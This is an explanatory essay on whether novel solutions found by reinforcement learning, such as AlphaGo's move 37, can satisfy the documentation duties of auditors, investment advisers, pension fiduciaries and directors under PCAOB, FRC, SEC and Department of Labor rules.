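# Can Novel Solutions Found by Reinforcement Learning Satisfy Professional Duties to Document One's Rationale?

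## What is a solution found by reinforcement learning, and what is a rationale?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by having it try actions and giving it a numerical score for what follows, so that it comes to favor actions that score well. A rationale is a person's account of why they decided as they did. Auditors, clinicians and fiduciaries (people who look after money or property on someone else's behalf, such as pension trustees) have a professional duty to record their rationale so that another qualified person can see what they decided and on what basis. RL makes that duty harder to meet because it can find good actions that no expert has demonstrated, through a process in which nobody writes down a reason.

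### How reinforcement learning works

Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, is a convenient example. At each turn, the system takes an *action* (a move) based on the *situation* (the arrangement of stones on the board). At the end of the game, it gets a *reward* of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The system's *policy* is the learned rule that maps a situation to an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

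Because the reward comes so late, many systems also learn to estimate *long-run value*, the reward to expect from a given situation onward. A move that gives up stones now can have a high long-run value if it tends to lead to wins, so a system can choose a move whose benefit the players can't yet see.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, went through the whole loop without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings, that takes in the board and outputs a probability for every possible move and a number *v* that estimates who will win. Before each move the program searches ahead, which usually yields better move probabilities than the network's first guess. It plays the game out against itself and stores the result, *z*. The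 training procedure then changes the network's settings so that *v* moves closer to *z* and the network's move probabilities move closer to the ones the search produced. The first training run began with random play and went through 4.9 million games in about three days. No step in this loop produces or scores a reason, and the result of training is a very long list of numbers, the network's settings, that the program uses to play Go extremely well.

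The main alternative is learning from human demonstrations. Engineers collect many situations, each paired with the action an expert took, and train the system to predict that action. Such a system learns ordinary practice, so a professional has a fair chance of recognizing what it proposes. But Silver and colleagues note that expert data may limit performance. They tested this by training a second network, of the same design as the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, to predict moves from a database of expert games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and at first also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated one of the world's best players.

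So AlphaGo Zero played better but was worse at predicting human experts' moves. It still rediscovered much of what Go players already knew, including several standard corner sequences, before it came to prefer previously unknown variations. Only those variations count as *novel solutions*, meaning strategies that RL finds and that differ from what human experts demonstrated or usually do.

Human scoring can also limit what RL discovers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that if an expert rates each action before anyone has seen its consequences, the system cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They want rewards to come from outcomes instead, such as exam results for a tutoring system or resting heart rate for a health assistant. They advocate RL but concede that earlier RL systems did not progress from closed problems with one precise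 reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. Professional work is mostly open-ended. Unlike a win at Go, "good for the patient" has to be represented by a number that somebody chose. A strategy may therefore look novel because it is better than what experts do, or because the number leaves out something they care about.

### Move 37

The best-known novel solution is a single move that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, played in a five-game match against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a short history of the project, DeepMind had first shown the program thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. A system can therefore find a novel solution even if it has learned from human games.

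AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities until this move changed his mind.

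The 1 in 10,000 figure is often quoted but proves little by itself. Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game, received the same figure, and a terrible blunder could be just as improbable. Move 37 was good because of the positions it led to, and nobody watching could see that at the time.

Suppose a Go player had been required to justify the move in writing when playing it. The experts in the room were against it. The player could have cited the program's own estimate that the move would help it win, and its record of five games to none against the European champion and a win over Lee in the first game. But the player could have said very little in the terms Go players use to explain moves to one another. Professionals, too, often have to write their justification before they know the outcome, and they don't get a clear win or loss afterward to settle whether the decision was right.

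### Systems that only act, and systems that also write

Many RL systems output only an action. In finance, deep hedging trains a neural network to decide how to rebalance a portfolio that offsets the risk of another position. According to *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training simulates many price paths, measures the risk in the hedging error left at the end, and adjusts the network to reduce that risk. Some critics say this isn't RL, partly because the learning signal arrives only at the end of each path, but the paper argues that a method with a single late signal can still be RL. The network outputs only a trade, so anyone who wants to know what lies behind it has to investigate. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) does this by distilling a trained policy into explicit, readable formulas.

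Choosing what to inspect is another case. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the US Internal Revenue Service on selecting tax returns to audit. These audits check taxpayers, which is a different job from auditing a company's accounts. They used a bandit method, a simple relative of RL in which each choice has its own reward and the system doesn't plan ahead through a chain of situations. The model takes in 500 items of data per return and outputs a list of returns. The reward is the adjustment the audit finds.

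One proposed version of the method may take some top-ranked returns outright. It sorts the rest into bands by predicted adjustment, picks a band at random with better odds for the riskier bands, and then draws a return at random from that band. Anybody who has to explain why that list includes one taxpayer rather than another from the same band can truthfully cite only chance. Random draws with known odds allow an unbiased estimate of how much tax goes unpaid nationally, which is a sound reason to use the method but doesn't explain why a particular return was picked.

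Medicine also has action-only systems, such as OVISS, a model for timing the start of the drug vasopressin in septic shock. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, examines OVISS.

Language models trained with RL are different because they produce a *chain of thought* before their answer, which is text that reads like someone working through the problem. Training does not have to check whether this text is true. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training an early version of the model with rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but with no constraint on what the reasoning contained.

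A professional who uses a system that outputs only actions gets no explanation from it and must write one. A language model can provide an explanation, often pages long, but it may not be true. A file full of fluent reasoning looks complete, so a reviewer may not think to ask where the reasoning came from.

### Three kinds of reason

People can want different things when they ask, "Why did you do that?" Suppose Maria is driving a client to the airport. Her navigation app directs her to leave the highway two exits early, and she does.

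The *system's reasons* are the factors that caused the system to produce its output. Suppose the app proposed the detour because its map still showed roadworks that had finished a week before. The *grounds* are the evidence and argument that support the decision, regardless of who or what proposed it. A truck had overturned farther along the highway and stopped traffic, so the grounds for leaving were excellent. The *professional's reasons* are why the responsible person accepted, changed or rejected the proposal. Maria knew nothing about the roadworks or the truck. She turned off because the app had saved her time on most mornings that month.

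All of this is true, and no part of it can replace another. The overturned truck justifies the detour but doesn't show that the app was working properly, and the same outdated entry may delay Maria by half an hour next week. Her own reason is harder to classify. A good track record is some evidence, so she had grounds for taking the detour, but much weaker ones than if she had known about the truck.

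### Faithful and plausible explanations

Now suppose the app had displayed the message "Heavy traffic ahead." It would have convinced Maria and correctly described the road, but been a false explanation of why the app rerouted her.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A *faithful explanation* accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A *plausible explanation* convinces people, in this case qualified readers, whether or not it is faithful. The paper is about systems that process language, but the distinction applies to any learned system.

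Their main worry is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge is then relying on a wrong account of the model. They also describe how easily a developer can produce such explanations, by attaching a separate text generator to the model and training the generator on explanations people have written. Its output will resemble those explanations, with no guarantee that any of it matches what the model did. Attaching such a generator to a hedging network or a dosing policy would produce well-phrased rationales for every trade or dose.

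Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, however carefully, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need an explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what mattered to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what drove the answer. Better tests intervene on the system, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation marks as decisive and checking whether the output changes. Such tests are better at exposing an unfaithful explanation than at confirming that an explanation is faithful.

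Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it won't match what the model does, and they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They ask instead for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, which they left as an open problem in 2020. Their view seems right, and it matters for professional duties because no complex model could satisfy a rule that required a perfect account of a system's reasons.

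A *rationalization* is a plausible explanation that someone builds to support a conclusion already reached, and presents as the reason for it. The explanation is not a rationalization unless it is presented as that reason. Maria hears about the truck on the radio at the airport. If she tells her client that they were lucky to turn off, because a truck was blocking the road, she is reporting grounds, which is fine. If she says she turned off because of the truck, she is rationalizing, and if she says the app sent them around the truck, she is rationalizing on the app's behalf. In both of these cases the truck was real, but it was not the reason for the turn.

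The duty to document could require an auditor, a trustee or a doctor who adopts a novel solution to record any of these reasons, but it may not be possible to supply all of them. A duty to record the system's reasons would require faithful explanations, which are hard to get and hard to check. A duty to record grounds would require the professional to find evidence for a strategy that experts hadn't thought of, and perhaps to restate it in concepts they already use. The professional's own reasons are the easiest to record honestly, but the only reason might be that the system had usually been right before. A reviewer would then have to decide whether that is enough.

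## What must an auditor's file show?

An auditor checks a company's accounts for *material misstatement*, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The auditor publishes a short opinion and keeps the support for it in a file of working papers, which colleagues and inspectors read but investors normally don't. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets the rules for that file in a standard called *AS 1215*. It dates from 2004, and an amended version takes effect on December 15, 2026. The standard doesn't mention AI, so auditors who use a learned system have to work out how its general rules apply.

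### What another auditor must be able to understand

Paragraph .02 of AS 1215 defines the file as the written record of the basis for the auditor's conclusions. Under paragraph .06A, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement must be able to understand the procedures the team performed, the evidence it obtained and the conclusions it reached. This reader must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The definition of an experienced auditor requires knowledge of auditing and the company's industry but not of machine learning, so a file that only a data scientist could follow would probably fail.

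These paragraphs mostly require grounds. Suppose an audit firm trains an RL system to choose which of a retailer's supplier invoices to test, and rewards it for each error the auditors find. One year it picks 60 small freight invoices that nobody on the team would have chosen. The auditors check them against delivery records and find that 20 charge for deliveries that never happened. The file needs the invoices, the delivery records and the conclusion. The system's reasons for picking those invoices make no difference to this finding, because they don't affect whether the deliveries happened.

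But suppose all 60 invoices are correct, and the team concludes that the retailer's invoices as a whole contain no material error. That conclusion depends on whether the system chose invoices likely to reveal such an error. To support it, the team needs evidence about the system, such as how many errors it caught on earlier audits and the results of checking a random sample of the invoices it didn't choose. An explanation of why it chose freight invoices would also help, if it accurately described how the system made that choice. The file therefore needs much more supporting evidence when the system finds no errors than when it finds some.

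It is debatable how much the reader must understand about the selection. Paragraph .06A covers the "nature" of each procedure, and a strict inspector could object that nobody understands the nature of a test if nobody can explain the choice of invoices. The firm could answer that paragraph .10 lets auditors identify the items they inspected with a list instead of a selection rule, such as every 40th invoice starting with number 452. But the inspector wants to know why testing those invoices was enough, and a list doesn't show that. The most sensible reading is probably that the file must show what the procedure is likely to catch and what it is likely to miss. That requires evidence of how the system behaves, which can be much less than a full explanation of its choices.

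Auditors also have to write more where the work takes more judgment. Paragraph .07 gives accounting estimates as an example, and it requires auditors to document any conclusion that a reader couldn't easily work out from the rest of the file. Using a system to choose the invoices still takes judgment, because somebody has to decide that the system is good enough to rely on. No reader could infer that decision from 60 freight invoices, so the file needs the professional's reasons for it.

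Under paragraph .08, auditors must also keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on a significant matter. Under paragraph .12, they must document disagreements within the team about those conclusions and the basis for resolving them. If AlphaGo's move 37 had been an audit judgment, the experts' objections would have belonged in the file. A computer system's output can also contradict the team's conclusion, even though the system isn't a team member. If it ranks a large contract as risky and the auditor decides that the contract is fine, the file should probably include both the ranking and the auditor's response to it. Because rationalizations tend to omit contrary evidence, this requirement may do more than any other to make them hard to write.

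### Reasons added late

Before the auditor issues a report, the team must have completed all necessary procedures and obtained enough evidence to support the report, and the supervisors must have finished their reviews. Paragraph .15 of the PCAOB standard then gives the team 14 days to assemble the final file. This limit already applies to firms that audited more than 100 listed companies in 2024, and for all other firms it starts with audits of fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2025. Once the file closes, nobody may remove anything from it, and the firm must normally keep it for seven years. Auditors may still add to it, but under paragraph .16 each addition must show its date, who prepared it and why it was added.

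Paragraph .09 covers gaps found after the file has closed. Suppose an inspector asks why the team relied on the freight invoices, and the file doesn't include the reason. The partner in charge may remember that the team had checked the system's record on earlier audits, but an oral explanation alone isn't enough. The partner needs other persuasive evidence, such as test results from before the report, and can use the oral explanation only to clarify that evidence.

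An auditor may document a reason late but can't present it as an earlier one. If the firm analyzes the system three months after the report, it can add the analysis to the file, dated when it was done. The analysis may well confirm the conclusion, but the team did not have it when it signed the report.

Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates audit in the UK. Its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), or ISA 230, contains much the same test of an experienced auditor who is new to the file. Its rule on oral explanations is broader than the American one, because they are never adequate support on their own, whether or not the file has closed. It also allows more time than the American standard, giving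 auditors 60 days to assemble the file. They may use this period to write down evidence that they had obtained, discussed and agreed before the date of the report, but not to carry out new procedures or reach new conclusions.

New work after the report is reserved for exceptional circumstances, such as when the auditor learns of a fact that already existed at the report date and might have changed the opinion. The auditor must then document what happened, the new work and its effect on the report. For any other change to a closed file, such as clarifying a working paper after an inspector's comments, the auditor must record the specific reason, the date and who made and reviewed the change. According to the standard's explanatory notes, documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate than documentation written at the time.

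ISA 230 also covers the auditor's reasons more directly than AS 1215. Auditors must document significant professional judgments. The standard's notes give examples, including the "rationale" for an auditor's conclusion when a rule requires the auditor to consider something and that consideration is significant for the audit. The notes also say that it isn't practicable to record every matter considered or every judgment made, so an auditor who relied on an RL system for something minor could reasonably leave out the rationale.

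### Departing from a requirement

ISA 230 allows for unusual methods. If an auditor judges it necessary, in exceptional circumstances, to depart from a relevant requirement, paragraph 12 requires the auditor to document how the alternative procedures achieve the aim of that requirement and the reasons for the departure.

Suppose an auditor is required to attend a company's inventory count, but a system proposes comparing delivery truck weights with sales records instead. The requirement is meant to establish that the goods exist, so the auditor would have to give grounds for believing that the comparison establishes this too. The reasons for the departure are the auditor's own, and the paragraph does not mention the system's reasons, so the auditor could satisfy it without knowing how the system came upon the idea.

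The rule covers only necessary departures, though. A flooded warehouse might make a departure necessary, but a system's estimate that truck weights work better than a visit probably wouldn't. Many novel solutions won't need this rule, because an unusual method that meets a requirement isn't a departure if the requirement leaves the method open. In that case, only the ordinary documentation rules apply.

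### Approximate explanations

The FRC, the UK regulator, went further than the standards in June 2025 by publishing *AI in audit*, which covers what firms should document about tools that use AI. The guidance isn't binding, and the FRC still assesses firms only against the standards.

Firms should record how they made a tool "appropriately explainable". The FRC defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand a tool's behavior or decisions, as opposed to its inner workings. How much explanation is appropriate depends on what the tool is for. An explanation may be approximate, and it may be *post hoc* (produced after the output, by a person or by software). For a neural network, it may describe how the inputs influence the output without describing the internal processing.

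This doesn't permit rationalization, because an explanation that an invoice's date raised its risk score is a claim about the system's reasons and can be false. Someone could test it by changing the date and watching the score. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted explanations that are faithful enough for a given use, and the FRC's approach is close to that. Its weak point is that, although firms should document why they are confident that a tool works as intended, including how they tested it, the guidance has no separate item for testing whether the tool's explanations are correct.

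In one case, the FRC explicitly lets the sources that support a conclusion replace some of the documentation of the AI tool. If an audit team uses a language model to research a company's business and checks all of its output against the cited sources, the team may document less about the model, because the checking makes it less relevant that an AI tool did the research.

Most of the documentation for a widely used tool, including the choice of model, the training and the tests, can stay in the firm's central records. The audit file needs a brief description of the tool, normally its version, the data or prompts the team entered, why the team thought the tool appropriate, and how it used the output. If the team ran the tool several times, it may judge whether to document every run or only the last. A team could rerun a tool until it gave a convenient answer, but ISA 230 limits this risk.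 Auditors who identify information inconsistent with their final conclusion on a significant matter must document how they dealt with it, although they needn't keep incorrect or superseded documents.

### The journal-testing example

The same guidance includes a fictional audit of a listed retailer. The audit firm has built a tool to look for fraud in *journals*, the individual entries in a company's ledger. The tool doesn't use RL, but it looks for journals that are unusual compared with the rest, so it can pick out entries that no auditor's rule would have caught.

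The FRC describes two designs without choosing between them. One uses statistical techniques that adapt to each set of data. The other trains a neural network on the company's transactions and adds software that estimates which features of a journal, such as its value or time of posting, contributed most to its being flagged. In both designs, users can see those features. The firm also keeps some conventional pass-or-fail rules, because the tool won't treat a journal to a strange account as unusual if the company makes such entries regularly.

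The team runs the tool and follows up each journal the tool rates as high risk. The firm's methodology requires the team to consider why the tool flagged a journal, to choose a suitable test. The team must also understand why it is reasonable for the AI model to identify that journal as unusual, and watch for signs that the tool is going wrong on this audit.

The tool has flagged some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team finds that the flagged values are correct, so it suspects that something may be wrong with the unflagged journals that share the description. It checks those and finds that the company gave them the wrong description, although the transactions are genuine. The team documents why it concludes that none of the journals is fraudulent and why it believes that the wrong descriptions are limited to the ones it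 found.

The evidence that each journal is genuine counts as grounds, and the team could have gathered it without knowing anything about the tool. The features behind the flag approximate the system's reasons, and the team uses them to decide where to look next. If the tool had flagged those journals for some other feature, and its explanation had wrongly pointed to their values, the team might have searched in the wrong place.

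The requirement to understand why a flag was reasonable is harder to classify. It is partly about grounds, since the team has to judge whether an uncommon value is a sensible sign of risk, but it could also invite rationalization. Anyone who looks at a journal long enough will find something odd about it, and could write that down as the reason the flag made sense. The fictional team avoids this by starting from the features the tool reports and checking them against the facts, a check that could have shown the flag was a mistake. A real team with 200 flags and a deadline may not be so careful.

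### Language models and agents

The second document, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), came out in March 2026. It covers language models and *agentic* systems, which pursue a goal through several steps with some freedom to decide how. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) says that the document codifies good practice and was not a response to failings the regulator had identified.

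Audit firms usually buy language models from other companies, so they often can't inspect the training data or the internal logic. The FRC doesn't think this rules the models out, but the lack of access may affect how much testing a firm should do. Firms can test ordinary cases, edge cases and known weaknesses, along with a wide variety of other cases because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will do badly. The FRC accepts a tool with a higher risk of faulty output if the alternatives would leave a greater overall risk of missing a misstatement.

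This helps novel solutions, because a firm can justify a method by how well it performs. But testers need a way to recognize a right answer. A specialist can check the refund terms a language model extracts from a contract by reading the same contract, but experts have no answer to compare with an RL system's choice of invoices when it follows a strategy none of them has considered. The firm would have to judge the system by its results, including what random samples like those of Henderson and colleagues reveal about the items it did not choose.

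One of the two worked examples in the FRC guidance shows how much can depend on such testing. A tool reads a company's contracts, looks for indicators of risk in how the company records its revenue, and scores each contract. The auditor then tests in detail the contracts that score above a certain level. By default, no human checks how the tool classified each contract. The firm's assurance depends both on how well the tool finds risky contracts and on how thoroughly the auditor tests the ones it selects. The audit file shows which contracts the tool selected, which risk indicators each one had, why the tool was appropriate for this audit, and what testing the auditor did. Those indicators are the system's reasons in a fairly strong sense, because the tool calculates the score from them. But people designed the workflow and chose the indicators, so the tool has little room to find a strategy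 of its own.

Some agentic systems can design their own work program, which is where a novel solution could enter an audit. The FRC warns of *non-compliant methodology*, the risk that a firm's approved methods fail to meet auditing standards even when the tool works and staff use it as instructed. For example, an AI tool may examine every transaction, where a traditional test would examine only a sample, but provide weaker evidence about each one. There may be no way to compare the two procedures numerically. The new procedure doesn't have to be as persuasive as the old one, as long as the firm doesn't overstate what it shows and the audit as a whole meets the standards. Even an excellent explanation of the tool's output wouldn't make up for evidence that is too weak.

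The guidance also suggests showing users the chain of thought that led to a tool's output, with references to the information it considered. The FRC suggests this to keep auditors from misinterpreting the output, not as audit evidence. The wording implies that the chain of thought led to the output, which may not be true. The references are more useful for the file because an auditor can check them. In the other worked example, a language model summarizes board minutes and must cite the passage behind each statement, and the auditor still reads the minutes afterward.

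### Developments since March 2026

Neither British document changes who is responsible. The accountants' body ACCA notes in *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* that regulatory accountability for the use of AI tools and for audit quality is unchanged. In November 2026 the FRC published further guidance, which *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) describes as helping firms stay independent when they use technology, a separate matter from documenting reasons.

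Firms are meanwhile trying much more ambitious systems. Umesh (2026) reported on November 19, in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*, that KPMG had completed its first AI-driven audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK-listed companies. The firm ran it alongside a conventional audit, so it can compare the two sets of conclusions, and the published opinion doesn't have to depend on the AI's.

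The IAASB is writing four guides on AI-enabled tools, none of which will add requirements. Its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* lists only the first as available. That guide covers basic concepts, responsibilities and risk assessment. The guide on how audit teams should use and oversee these tools is due in April or May 2027.

Binding change is more likely to come from the standards on evidence. In August 2026, the IAASB proposed revisions to three of them, covering audit evidence, analytical procedures and the auditor's response to risk. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) would redefine audit evidence to suit digital information, and is open for comment until December 15, 2026. The final definition could matter more than any rule about explanations to an auditor with a clean result from a system that nobody fully understands, because it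 will affect what counts as grounds for the auditor's conclusion.

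## What must a fiduciary be able to show?

Auditing standards require auditors to keep a file, however good their work is, but a fiduciary can often decide well, write nothing down and break no rule. The missing record becomes a problem if a client or a court later asks how the fiduciary reached the decision.

Fiduciaries owe a duty of loyalty, which means putting the interests of the people they act for ahead of their own, and a duty of care. Courts mostly judge care by process. They look at what the fiduciary investigated and considered with the information available at the time, and a bad result doesn't prove that the process was bad. Some rules require fiduciaries to write down their reasons. Under others, doing so is only wise, and English trustees can usually refuse to explain their decisions.

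### Investment advisers

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment advisers in the United States, explains their duty of care in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). An adviser needs a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and a reasonable belief that the advice is in the client's best interest. For that belief to be reasonable, the adviser must investigate the investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser can breach this duty through carelessness, without meaning to deceive anyone.

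Suppose an RL system proposes that Daniel, a retired teacher, move a tenth of his savings from government bonds into a fund that owns shipping containers, an investment nobody at his advisory firm had thought of. The SEC's list of factors to consider includes an investment's unusual features, its liquidity (how easily the client can turn it into cash), its likely performance in different market conditions and the cost of getting out. Daniel's adviser could study all of these without knowing anything about the system, and they would supply the grounds for the advice.

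But the adviser may have to investigate the system too. Suppose the engineers rewarded it for choosing investments whose value rises steadily. Nobody trades the containers from day to day, so the fund's manager estimates their value four times a year, and the recorded value doesn't change in between. The system would therefore rate the fund as almost free of risk, and an adviser who wrote "low-risk diversifier" in Daniel's file would be repeating its mistake. The adviser could avoid this with an ordinary check of how the fund gets its prices, but someone who knew what the system had learned to favor would be much more likely to make that check.

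The SEC has acted against advisers who didn't independently or reasonably investigate what they recommended, including one who put clients into offshore funds. An adviser who trusted an RL system without investigating its recommendations would be in a similar position. Advisers must also describe their methods of analysis in Form ADV, a disclosure document, and explain the material risks of each significant method. A firm that relies heavily on an RL system would probably have to describe it there, though only in general terms.

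None of this obliges the adviser to write down why Daniel got this advice. The SEC's books-and-records rule, Rule 204-2, requires advisers to keep a memorandum of each order and copies of written communications about their recommendations. The memorandum must identify the person at the firm who recommended the trade, but it needn't give the reason. The rule has traditionally required a record of the reasons only when an adviser sends ten or more people a bulletin that recommends a security without explaining why. Still, an SEC examiner may well ask why a retired teacher owns shipping containers, and an adviser with nothing in writing would have to answer from memory.

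### Brokers, and reports written for the client

American brokers generally aren't fiduciaries, but since 2020 an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest has held them to a similar standard when they recommend investments to ordinary customers. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. The firm must keep the information it collects from the customer and provides to them, but it doesn't have to record the basis for each recommendation.

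When the SEC adopted the rule, it left that choice to firms and encouraged them to base it on risk. It suggested that they might record their reasoning for a complex product, or for a recommendation that seems at first sight to conflict with the customer's objectives. Novel solutions will often look odd at first, so a broker who followed this suggestion would document them more fully than ordinary advice.

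Some kinds of advice are subject to a stricter rule. In 2020 the US Department of Labor created an exemption that let advisers accept certain payments the law would otherwise forbid. Advisers who relied on it when recommending that someone move savings out of a workplace pension plan had to document the specific reasons why the move was in the saver's best interest.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a firm that advises a retail client to provide a suitability report. The report must explain how the advice fits the client's objectives and circumstances, including how long they want to invest, what they know about investing, their attitude to risk and how much they can afford to lose. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has similar rules. For advice outside the MiFID rules, it requires the firm to explain why it concluded that the recommendation was suitable and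 to point out possible disadvantages.

These reports explain the grounds for a recommendation. Daniel's would have to explain why a retired man with his income can afford to have money in containers that he may not be able to sell quickly. The report doesn't have to say how the firm came up with the idea, although the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, expects firms that give automated advice to tell clients how far humans are involved. Under EU rules, using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for judging suitability.

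A firm writes the report after deciding on the recommendation, so the report could easily be a rationalization. The firm needs to have compared the investment with Daniel's circumstances before recommending it, in a way that could have led it to say no. A language model could write a persuasive suitability report for almost any fund, so a persuasive report is weak evidence that anyone made the comparison.

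### Pension plans

In the United States, a 1974 law called ERISA governs most private workplace pension plans. It requires fiduciaries to act with the care, skill and diligence of a prudent person familiar with such matters. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), a rule proposed in March, reviews how courts have applied this standard. Courts focus on how the fiduciary investigated the decision and refuse to judge it by its results. One court wrote that the duty "requires prudence, not prescience." A judge who applied this standard to AlphaGo's move 37 would ignore how the rest of the game went and consider only the information the player had when choosing the move.

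The proposal deals with 401(k) plans, in which each employee chooses from a menu of funds and a fiduciary, often a committee, chooses the menu. The fiduciary must review six factors objectively, thoroughly and analytically, and make a determination about each: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, a suitable benchmark and complexity. The fiduciary could use an RL system to help pick funds, or could pick a fund whose manager trades with RL.

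The committee would probably find the problem with Daniel's containers when it considered valuation, because it has to determine that someone can value the fund accurately and on time. The complexity factor is harder, and requires the committee to decide whether it can understand the investment well enough to do its job or must get qualified help. In 1996, the Department of Labor similarly told fiduciaries to get enough information to understand a derivative before buying it, including, where appropriate, simulations of how it would perform under stress.

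Several of the proposal's examples let a committee rely on an adviser's written explanation, but only if the committee "reads, critically reviews, and understands" it. A technical appendix that nobody on the committee could follow wouldn't count. The committee has to understand the investment, such as what the fund holds and how it could lose money, and it seems possible to do that without knowing why the fund's RL system made a particular trade. But if the system can change the fund's holdings completely within a week, the committee would need to know much more about the limits on what the system can do.

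The department adds that there is no presumption against new or innovative designs. A committee considering one should look for the best comparison available, and if the fund has no history, it can use the record of an investment with similar strategies and risks. Such an investment may be hard to find when the fund's selling point is a strategy that nobody else has.

The department finalized the rule on December 8, 2026. According to *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* (Almazora, 2026), fiduciaries who work through the six factors, make a reasonable judgment and act on it will count as having met their duty of prudence. This route is optional. The final rule no longer presumes that such fiduciaries were prudent, but their discretionary judgment is still entitled to deference. The rule takes effect 65 days after publication in the Federal Register and doesn't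 apply to earlier decisions.

The most relevant change restores the requirement to "act accordingly", which was in the department's 1979 regulation but not in the March draft. Almazora explains that this means the fiduciary's choice must be based on its analysis. Suppose a committee picks a fund because an RL system ranked it first, and then asks a junior employee to write a page on each of the six factors. Even if the pages are accurate and the fund is excellent, the committee didn't choose the fund because of them. The requirement thus brings the professional's reasons into a rule that otherwise concerns grounds. It will be hard to enforce, because a committee that did base its decision on the analysis could produce the same six pages.

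The six factors don't create a general duty to record reasons, but after the March proposal the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) advised clients that a well-documented selection process would be critical to managing their legal risk. The Department of Labor has occasionally required written reasons for unusual choices. A 2020 rule allowed fiduciaries to break a tie between investments on non-financial grounds, such as environmental benefits, only if they documented why the financial factors hadn't settled the choice. The department dropped that documentation requirement in 2022. Almazora (2026) reports in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* that the department proposed in November 2026 to end such tiebreakers altogether.

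### Directors and their experts

Company directors are fiduciaries too, and courts normally leave their business decisions alone. The best-known exception is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), decided by the Supreme Court of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had approved its sale at $55 a share during a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had suggested the price to the buyer himself, but they had no study of the company's value and hadn't read the merger agreement.

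The court found the directors grossly negligent. They pointed out that $55 was nearly 50% above the market price, but the court held that the premium couldn't show the price was fair without a sound valuation to compare it with. A model's impressive record could mislead a board in the same way. The record is real evidence, but it may not settle the question the board has to decide. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the case is now less of a financial threat.

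Directors can also defend themselves by showing they relied on others. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reports from anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's expertise. The Trans Union directors tried this defense, but the court refused to treat Van Gorkom's talk as a report because he didn't know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing.

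The section probably doesn't allow a model to be the expert, because it refers to a "person", and Delaware's general definition of that word covers individuals and organizations but not software. A director might argue that the model's output is one of the company's records, and that the section protects reliance on records without mentioning expertise. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this, because a board could then protect itself by adding any document to the company's files.

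The more promising route is for a human expert to examine the model's proposal and present it to the board, but it may be hard to say whose expertise covers it. If a model that prices acquisitions proposes a deal structure that no banker has seen, a data scientist who knows how engineers trained the model can vouch for its tests, and an investment banker who knows what comparable companies sold for can check the familiar parts. The board may still have nobody competent to vouch for the whole proposal.

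### Trustees who needn't explain

Professionals don't always owe somebody an explanation, and English trust law is the clearest example. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1965), a beneficiary of a family trust was unhappy with how the trustees had divided its money and asked for the minutes of their meetings and other papers. The Court of Appeal held that trustees exercising this kind of discretion generally don't have to give beneficiaries their reasons, or hand over documents that would reveal them. The judges feared that disclosure would cause family quarrels and make the trustees' job impossible.

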